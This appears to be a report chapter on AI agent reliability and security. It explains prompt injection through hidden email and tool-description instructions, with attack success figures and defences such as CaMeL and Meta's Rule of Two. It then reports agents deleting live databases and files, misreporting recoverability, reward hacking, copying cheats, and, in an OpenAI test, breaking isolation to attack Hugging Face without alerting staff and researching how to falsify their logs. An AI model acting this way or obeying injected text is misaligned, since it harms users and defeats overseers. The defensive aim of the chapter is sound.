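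If success falls as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon for this work is probably around two or three hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours, about four to six times as long. The ratio is rough because OpenAI's staff may have used other models, but it fits OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original set.

The growth rate differs less than the level does. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, a rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon became about 3.6 times as long. March and OpenAI's report were at most eight months apart, so the horizon doubled about every four months. This assumes that people delegated the same mix of tasks throughout, which they may not have.

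The research organisation Epoch AI put six models through a work trial, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. An agent can reach a long time horizon by succeeding at half the tasks in a narrow range, but an employee has to do several kinds of work well enough for others to rely on.

### Do the charts overstate what agents can do?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasters have been relying on the wrong evidence. Naam compares forecasts based on METR's charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction of the trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.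 Those ratios imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's findings on messy tasks support this.

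The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Naam estimated most of the long horizons in the comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into the horizons that METR might have found. For the strongest models, these estimates fall in the range where METR had called its own measurements unreliable. Naam acknowledges the objections that the index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead of both companies.

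The choice of an 80% success rate also matters because some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to find the cause of an effect that turns out not to exist, or to analyse a file the agent has no permission to open. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so few of them should be impossible.

Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose GPT-5's curve described its success on possible tasks, and 15% of all tasks at every length were impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, GPT-5 would have to succeed on $0.80/0.85 \approx 94\%$ of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, and its 50% horizon from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon longer than zero.

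Whether to count these tasks depends on what the measurement is for. A manager who wants to know how much delegated work will get finished should include them, because they take up time no matter who is to blame. A forecaster who wants to know how capable the model is should leave them out, or measure how often skilled people fail at the same tasks.

Another reply to Naam is that people choose which tasks to delegate. Researchers who have learned that an agent handles routine analysis may stop recording it as a separate task, or include it in a larger request, and hand over harder problems instead. The success rate at a given length would then rise more slowly than the agent's ability. But if people delegate only the tasks they expect an agent to complete, the records will make it look more capable than it would be on all their work. We can't tell from the difference between 23% and 46% which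 effect was stronger.

An hour may also represent different amounts of work on the two scales. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's staff may estimate how long it would take them, given their years of knowledge of the project. If an insider needs a quarter of a newcomer's time, an eight-hour task on METR's scale is a two-hour task on the company's. This alone would make the company's horizon look four times shorter for an agent of the same ability.

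A company can avoid most of these problems in its own records. Before each task starts, the person delegating it should write down the kind of work and how long it would take a named colleague. Afterwards, someone should record whether the agent finished without help, finished after a correction or failed, and separately mark any task that turned out to be impossible. The company can also measure how much people's choice of tasks to delegate affects the success rate by giving the agent a random sample of all the team's tasks, including ones nobody would normally delegate.

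## Protecting an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads

The agent that works overnight on unpaid invoices reads emails from customers, and anyone can email an accounts department. Suppose a message begins as an ordinary query about a bill and ends with an instruction to forward the last month's emails to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a stranger receives the department's correspondence with other customers. This is called prompt injection. Someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it came from its user.

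The attacker doesn't have to pick a target, because one such email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, 2026).

### How an email becomes an instruction

The attack runs through the agent's normal loop:

1. Someone in accounts asks which customers dispute their invoices.
2. The model writes a call to read recent emails, and the harness adds the messages to the context.
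3. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's line as parts of one sequence of tokens.
4. The model writes a call to the forwarding tool.
5. The harness checks that the call has the right format and that the agent may use the mail account, then runs it.

All the software around the model worked as designed. The agent had valid access to the mail account, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

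The fault lies in step 3. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. The harness can label the email as a tool result, but the model may still obey instructions in it. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text for language models.

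A rule to ignore every instruction in a document would also prevent some legitimate work. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense-claim task, for example, the agent had to follow a PDF guide. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't do well on it by ignoring every instruction it reads.

### Willison's three ingredients

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The forwarding attack needs all three, so removing any one stops it but also limits what the agent can do.

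| What the developer removes | Effect on the attack | What the invoice agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | The ledger and earlier correspondence |
| Untrusted content | The stranger's line never reaches the model | Emails from anyone outside a trusted list |
| A way to send data out | The emails stay inside the company | Sending reminders and opening web pages |

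The last row is harder to achieve than it looks, because an agent without an email tool can still leak data through a web request, an image it loads from an outside server, or a link it gives the user to click.

Researchers have found all three ingredients together in real products. In 2025, GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and propose code changes in a way that exposed private data.

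The same year, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, according to Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in text too small to notice. Google's Gemini model followed the instructions, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals had used the same route.

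Willison lists 17 such findings between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The companies fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route that let data out. The models could still follow injected instructions, but they could no longer send the result anywhere.

### Tool descriptions, servers and memory

An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description. The harness loads an MCP server's tool descriptions before any work begins, so these instructions reach the model even in runs that never call the tool. The model also has more reason to follow them than a line in an email, because they appear in text meant to guide its behavior.

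Reading a server's tool descriptions once isn't enough, because its operator can change them later. A developer can save the approved versions and have the harness refuse any server whose descriptions no longer match. This doesn't protect against instructions hidden in tool results, because even a server with an honest operator will pass on whatever strangers have written in an email account or issue tracker.

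MCP also makes it easy to combine the three ingredients by accident. One server might give access to the ledger, another might read web pages and a third might send messages. Each could be reasonable by itself, and the companies that made them have no control over what a customer connects them to. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three ingredients at once.

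Memory lets an injected instruction outlast the run in which the agent read it. Suppose the invoice agent copies a line from the stranger's email into its notes: "Copies of all statements also go to this address." The next night, a new run reads the notes without the email in its context, so the line looks like a fact that the agent established earlier. Deleting the email leaves the note in place, so someone has to find that as well. Compaction can have the same effect within a single run if the summary records a request but not who made it.

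The harness can reduce this risk by storing the source of every note and continuing to treat anything taken from an email as untrusted. It can also limit what the agent may save, for example by using a field that accepts only "disputed" or "not disputed" and so cannot contain an instruction.

### Testing resistance

*AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers a standard way to measure the problem, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its design. The agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel booking service or a team chat. Each test pairs a harmless request from the user with an attacker's harmful goal. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email.

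After the run, a program inspects the simulated accounts, rather than relying on the agent's own description, to see whether the money moved or the email went out. AgentDojo also gives the agent each harmful goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can carry it out. Without that check, an agent too weak to make a bank transfer would look secure.

Testers need to report completed tasks alongside blocked attacks, since an agent that refuses to read email would block every attack sent by email but fail tasks that require reading it. They also need to report the number of attempts, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for independent attempts with success rate $p$.

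If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a thousand attempts produce ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.996%. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is still 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a measured rate of 1% as still a meaningful risk.

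Real attempts aren't independent, however. The table compares measured rates with what the formula predicts from the success rate on one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier test | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | nearly 100% |
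| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan's 2026 test | 0.6% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, same test | 0.4% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same test | 0.1% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | 1.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic. Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some attacks almost always fail against a given model while others often succeed. But an email that works against one agent will probably work against many others with the same model and harness.

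The 2026 test, built by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and model developers, has 37 scenarios. Gray Swan took attacks from its public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on several models. The most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which of its own models to report and left out those the competitions had targeted.

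An agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions depends as much on the kind of work it does as on the model. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in programming and 0.0% with ordinary tool calls. The earlier Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming setting, but the same kind of attack often worked when it operated a computer. The most relevant figure for a company is therefore the one that matches how its agent will work.

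Scores also depend on which attacks the test contains. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the model's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks can't show how it would fare against someone who studies its defences. Anthropic warns in its system card that such tests can give a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues got past published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

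Gray Swan's tool Shade imitates this kind of attacker. It trains on a set of scenarios to improve its attacks. Gray Swan tested programming agents with a new, stronger version, making 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The probes in the table are Anthropic's filters, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models could reason before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached |
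|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios. Anthropic rightly calls the test highly permissive. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but they do show that a determined attacker with enough access can still get past both the model and its filters.

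All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request instead. A separate filter, meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach, while the figures imply that attacks succeeded on about 90% of those Opus 4.8 answered. The filter had made the agent easier to hijack, which Anthropic could find only by testing the whole system.

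Attacks succeeded less often in tests of other work. In September's test of computer use, attackers succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes, and the two successes came in different scenarios out of 14. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, no attack succeeded with all of Anthropic's safeguards on. By the calculation used earlier for invoices, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios. Anthropic had also developed the browser attacks against an older model, so they weren't adapted to the safeguards in the test.

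### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | Guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore injected instructions | None, only better odds | The attacker finds wording that works |
| Filters on what the agent reads or does | None, only better odds | The attacker adapts the text to pass them |
| Human approval | Nothing on the list happens until a person agrees | The person agrees without reading |
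| Limits on what untrusted text can affect | Blocked actions can't happen, whatever the text | The rules are wrong or leave a route open |

Training and filters let the agent keep all its tools, and they work well together. Anthropic's auto mode, now the default in its programming agent Claude Code, combines probes on incoming text with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. But Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers will look for the other 5%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

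Human approval would stop the forwarding email if the person noticed the strange address, but a person who gets 300 approval requests a night may stop looking. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email while tired from jet lag.

The remaining approach is to limit what can happen if the model obeys the attacker. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a set of such designs from 11 researchers at organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. All the designs stop the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Microsoft's FIDES does this by tracking where information came from and controlling where it can go. CaMeL, the best-known example, is based on the same method.

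### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. That design uses one model to plan the work and call tools without ever seeing untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, to read that text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design, because the reading model can still return a false value, such as the attacker's address in place of a customer's.

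Suppose someone in accounts asks the agent to send the customer Belmont a statement, using the address in Belmont's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = latest_email(customer="Belmont")
address = ask_reader("Where should we send statements?",
                     email, returns=EmailAddress)
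statement = get_statement(customer="Belmont")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=statement)
```

2. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. It marks `email` as untrusted.
3. The reading model looks at the email and returns an address. It can't call any tools, and its answer has to be in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks `address` as untrusted too, because it came from `email`.
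5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the company's rules. If the address is on the trusted list, the statement goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user or blocks the email.

A line in Belmont's email telling the agent to forward other messages has no effect. The planning model never receives it, the reading model can't forward anything, and the program contains no forwarding step. The attacker can still change the address, but the check in step 5 catches that. This approach is more precise than deciding once whether the agent may send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandboxed agent can still leak data through a plausible email if the sandbox permits email.

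The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. The CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), reports that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with it and 84% without any defence. The loss could be larger on tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because CaMeL follows a plan fixed in advance.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and every gap in the trusted list leads to another approval request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a program's data can flow. The DeepMind researchers say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Its guarantee covers the actions the rules describe, and the reading model can still be misled about facts.

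### The Rule of Two

A developer who can't build a special interpreter can apply a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's three ingredients and allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

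An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changes as well as leaks. For example, an injected instruction to mark an invoice as paid would cost the company money even if no data leaked.

Meta allows an agent's properties to change partway through a task. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal records. Text injected by a web page might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the records out.

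Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent from repeating false information it has read, and that it fails if the person supervising approves every request. Memory creates another problem because the rule applies to a single session, which Meta treats as one context window. If a new session reads notes that an earlier one took from customers' emails, the new session has property A from the start.

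The invoice agent as first described has all three properties, because it reads customers' emails, queries the ledger and sends reminders. Requiring approval for each reminder would satisfy the rule if the agent had no other way to send information out, such as opening web links. The developer could instead split the work between two agents. The first would read each customer's emails and return only "disputed", "not disputed" or "unclear". It would have no access to the ledger and no tools for sending anything. The second would use that answer and the ledger to prepare the reminders, without seeing the emails.

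A customer could still avoid a reminder by adding hidden text that makes the reading agent answer "disputed", but disputing the bill would be just as easy. The answer has to stay that short because a summary in the reading agent's own words could carry the stranger's instruction to the agent that has the ledger.

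## Limiting the damage from an agent's own mistakes and shortcuts

An agent can do serious harm even if nobody attacks it. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one action in 10,000 destroys something, the company should expect about one destructive error a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

That error rate would be excellent for finishing tasks, since an agent that makes one error in 10,000 steps completes a 300-step job without a mistake 97% of the time. The rate is also hard to verify beforehand. By the calculation used for the invoice test, a company would need about 30,000 varied actions without a destructive error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. A builder therefore has to plan for such errors and limit the damage each one can do.

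### Errors, misread instructions and cheating

The invoice agent could cause damage in three different ways:

- It could make a plain error, such as marking invoice 1024 as paid when the payment was for invoice 1042.
- It could misread an instruction and successfully do something nobody wanted. Told to "clear out the old drafts", it might delete reminders that are waiting for approval.
- It could cheat. If the harness requires a draft or a recorded reason for every unpaid invoice, the agent might write "customer disputes amount" on 200 invoices without opening the customers' emails.

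Asking an agent to recheck its work often reveals plain errors. It is less likely to help when the agent has misread an instruction, because the agent will probably read it the same way again. Instructions are a weak protection against cheating, because an agent that cheats may already be ignoring an instruction.

### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback function restored it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

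A similar deletion in April 2026 shows how several weaknesses can combine. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the live database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took about nine seconds.

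The agent said afterwards, when asked, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models' explanations of their past actions are not reliable evidence, but this one fits what happened. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, writes that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and sent the deletion directly to Railway's API, the interface that programs use. The API deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway eventually restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere.

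Agents have also deleted ordinary files. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes after he asked it to renumber pages. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Cross also describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite an instruction to change only a test copy. The apparent cause was a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another folder. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats that case as an allegation.

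*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user complaints and sorts them with a language model. It labels 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, or cheating. Some complaints have more than one label, and 3.4% are rated severe. These figures aren't rates of failure per task, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well. They probably also understate cheating, which users may never notice.

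### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of cheating happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had begun by looking for a general way to fool that program, and their search led to the attack.

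The agents often recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment, but most continued anyway, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Only a few considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did.

The test concerned hacking, which is far from the work of an accounts department, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't examine earlier incidents in training or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. Even so, the incident is strong evidence that a builder can't rely on an agent to stop, or to tell someone, when it knows it is acting outside its assignment.

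### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on what the company calls ordinary tasks. It averages each model's results across 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

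| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, where agents had to free up space in a shared store of program files, one agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. That agent could equally have misread an instruction, so the tracker covers more than deliberate attempts to fool a test.

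The request to free up space resembles real maintenance work. But a test of cheating has to offer an opportunity to cheat, and many everyday tasks don't have an obvious one, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't mean an agent will cheat on one job in 25. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

The tracker is more useful for comparing models, at least when their scores are far apart. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so more tests could change its rank among close rivals, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

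The UK government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five models without prompting any of them to cheat. All five took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

### Why agents cheat

Training is one cause of shortcuts, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models can arrive at solutions their developers never intended. A model that has learned to make tests pass may edit the test when it can't fix the program.

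The task itself can give an agent the opportunity to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby data, or altering the scoring function. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents gave an explicit reason for the shortcut in 72% of the cases of cheating, often treating it as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI also notes that agents sometimes cheat while mentioning the instruction that forbids it.

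Agents also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before there was anything to copy. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

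The effect carried over to new problems, even when the record was empty. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. A harness for several agents should therefore remove a rejected cheat from the shared record instead of only labelling it. If the cheat had lasting effects, a note can describe what needs repair without showing how the cheat worked.

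A builder can check for cheating by planting a shortcut in a test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to command-line tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent cheated. For the invoice agent, the builder could put a file of expected answers in a folder the agent is told not to open, then check whether the agent opened the file.

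### Limiting what the agent can reach

Several protections together can make lasting damage much rarer. Let $N$ be the number of actions a day and $e$ the share that would destroy something. If protections block a share $b$ of the destructive actions, and the company can undo a share $r$ of the rest, the expected number of lasting losses per day is

$$N e (1-b)(1-r).$$

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a destructive mistake, it causes one loss a day. Blocking 90% of these mistakes and undoing 99% of the rest reduces that to one loss every 1,000 days. This calculation assumes that the mistakes that get past the block are no harder to undo than the others, which may not hold. At PocketOS, the call that crossed from staging into production also deleted the customer's backups.

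The first protection is to give the agent only the access its job needs. The invoice agent needs to read the ledger and the emails and to write drafts, but not to delete anything. A read-only database account stops it from changing the ledger, whether it makes an error, misreads an instruction or cheats. It could still overwrite 300 good drafts, because its job requires write access to them.

An agent can also use any password or token it finds, so the builder should search the agent's environment for stored credentials and replace broad, permanent tokens with ones that expire quickly and cover a single system. Abdelwahab describes a newer Railway connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens with limited permissions.

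The next step is to run the agent in an isolated environment, with copies of the data and no access to the originals. This works well for programming, where an agent can break a copy repeatedly and a person can accept only the finished change. It works less well for the invoice job, because a copy of the ledger doesn't include payments that arrive overnight.

Isolating an agent in a test environment fails if something still connects that environment to the live system. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it. The developer with 48,000 files had a test copy, but the link apparently led back to the real project. Before an agent starts, the builder should try to reach the live system from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

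### Trying an action first and undoing it later

A trial run shows what an action would do without letting it take effect. In many databases, the harness can wrap a deletion in a transaction and then cancel it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM drafts WHERE created_at < '2026-11-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

In a trial run, the database reports how many rows the command deleted, then restores them. If someone expected to clear about 20 old drafts and the count is 312, the instruction or the query is wrong. A trial run is therefore one of the few protections that can expose a misread instruction before it does harm. The harness should add the commands that begin and roll back the transaction, so that the model can't leave out the rollback.

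Someone or something still has to compare the result with what the user wanted. A list of file paths might not have revealed the problem with the directory junction, because files behind such a link appear to be inside the test copy. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, have no trial version, although the harness can show the draft and the recipient before the email is sent.

Reversible operations protect against errors that nobody notices until after they happen. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) changed its API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. That is long enough to undo a mistake found the next morning, but not one made at 6 p.m. on Friday and found 63 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday.

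Backups can cover longer periods, but only if the agent can't delete them with the same credentials. Lemkin's case is a reason to check the recovery system directly instead of asking the agent whether recovery is possible. It is best to practise a restore before anything goes wrong. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can recall a letter that has been sent, and restoring last night's ledger would erase the record of this morning's payments unless someone enters them again.

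### Limits on spending and volume

A spending limit stops an agent that repeats a failed call all night or starts far more sub-agents than the job needs. The harness has to enforce this limit, as it does with budgets for tool calls.

However, the money an agent spends is a poor measure of the damage it does, since deleting a database may cost a fraction of a cent. The builder can also limit what the agent changes, such as ten payments or 100 deleted files per run. If the harness had stopped the agent at 100 files, the developer who lost 48,000 would have lost only 100. A limit on commands would have been less useful if one command deleted a whole folder. No limit on volume prevents a single payment to the wrong supplier.

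### Approval for steps that can't be undone

Requiring approval for every action is impractical at this scale. Reviewing a day's 10,000 requests at ten seconds each would take a person about 28 hours. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. If only irreversible calls needed approval, a person would have about 80 requests a day to review at that rate, which would take about 13 minutes.

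People check individual actions less as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it's little help against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

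When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. A company can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting simulated requests that they should refuse, such as a reminder addressed to the wrong customer, and counting how many they approve.

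An approval request should state the action's effect in terms the reviewer can judge. A reviewer is more likely to approve "Run volumeDelete" by mistake than "Permanently delete the live database and its backups". The harness should get this description from the system that will carry out the action, because a model that wrongly guessed the action would affect only staging would repeat that mistake in its request.

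Jeremy Crane, the head of PocketOS, argued that destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. Railway now has a file-deletion command that won't run for an AI agent and requires a person. Such a check works only if every route to the action passes through it. The 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard did not protect PocketOS, because the agent never used the dashboard.

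### Logs the agent can't change

A log can show which records need repair and whether the agent broke a rule, although it doesn't prevent the first error. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved some deception as well as overreach. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The list covers only incidents that companies reported or METR found, and the worst ones may be missing.

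The agents in the OpenAI incident went further and researched how to falsify or delete their own records. METR found that they had developed some working techniques. The harness should therefore write the log itself, to a location the agent has no permission to modify.

A person or program also has to read the log. For the invoice agent, a program could compare the recorded reasons with the tool calls every morning and flag any invoice marked "customer disputes amount" if the agent never opened the related emails.

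## Whether a model could do without tools

Each tool gives an agent another way to cause damage, and many give attackers another way to reach the agent. Builders would therefore gain a lot from a model that needed fewer tools. Researchers disagree about how much a model could know and calculate without them.

Those who see tools as a lasting part of AI point out that a trained model is a fixed set of numbers, so it has limited room for facts and doesn't change when the world does. It also works by producing likely text, which is an unreliable way to do exact arithmetic. Databases and calculators already do these jobs with little computation and almost no errors. On this view, even a model with perfect memory would still use external records.

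Others see tools as a workaround. In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, an article from the AI company Percepta, Tzamos (2026) compares a model that calls a code interpreter to a person in an aeroplane, who still can't fly unaided. On this view, a model that can describe a calculation but can't carry it out lacks an ability that a better design could supply.

### How many facts fit in a model

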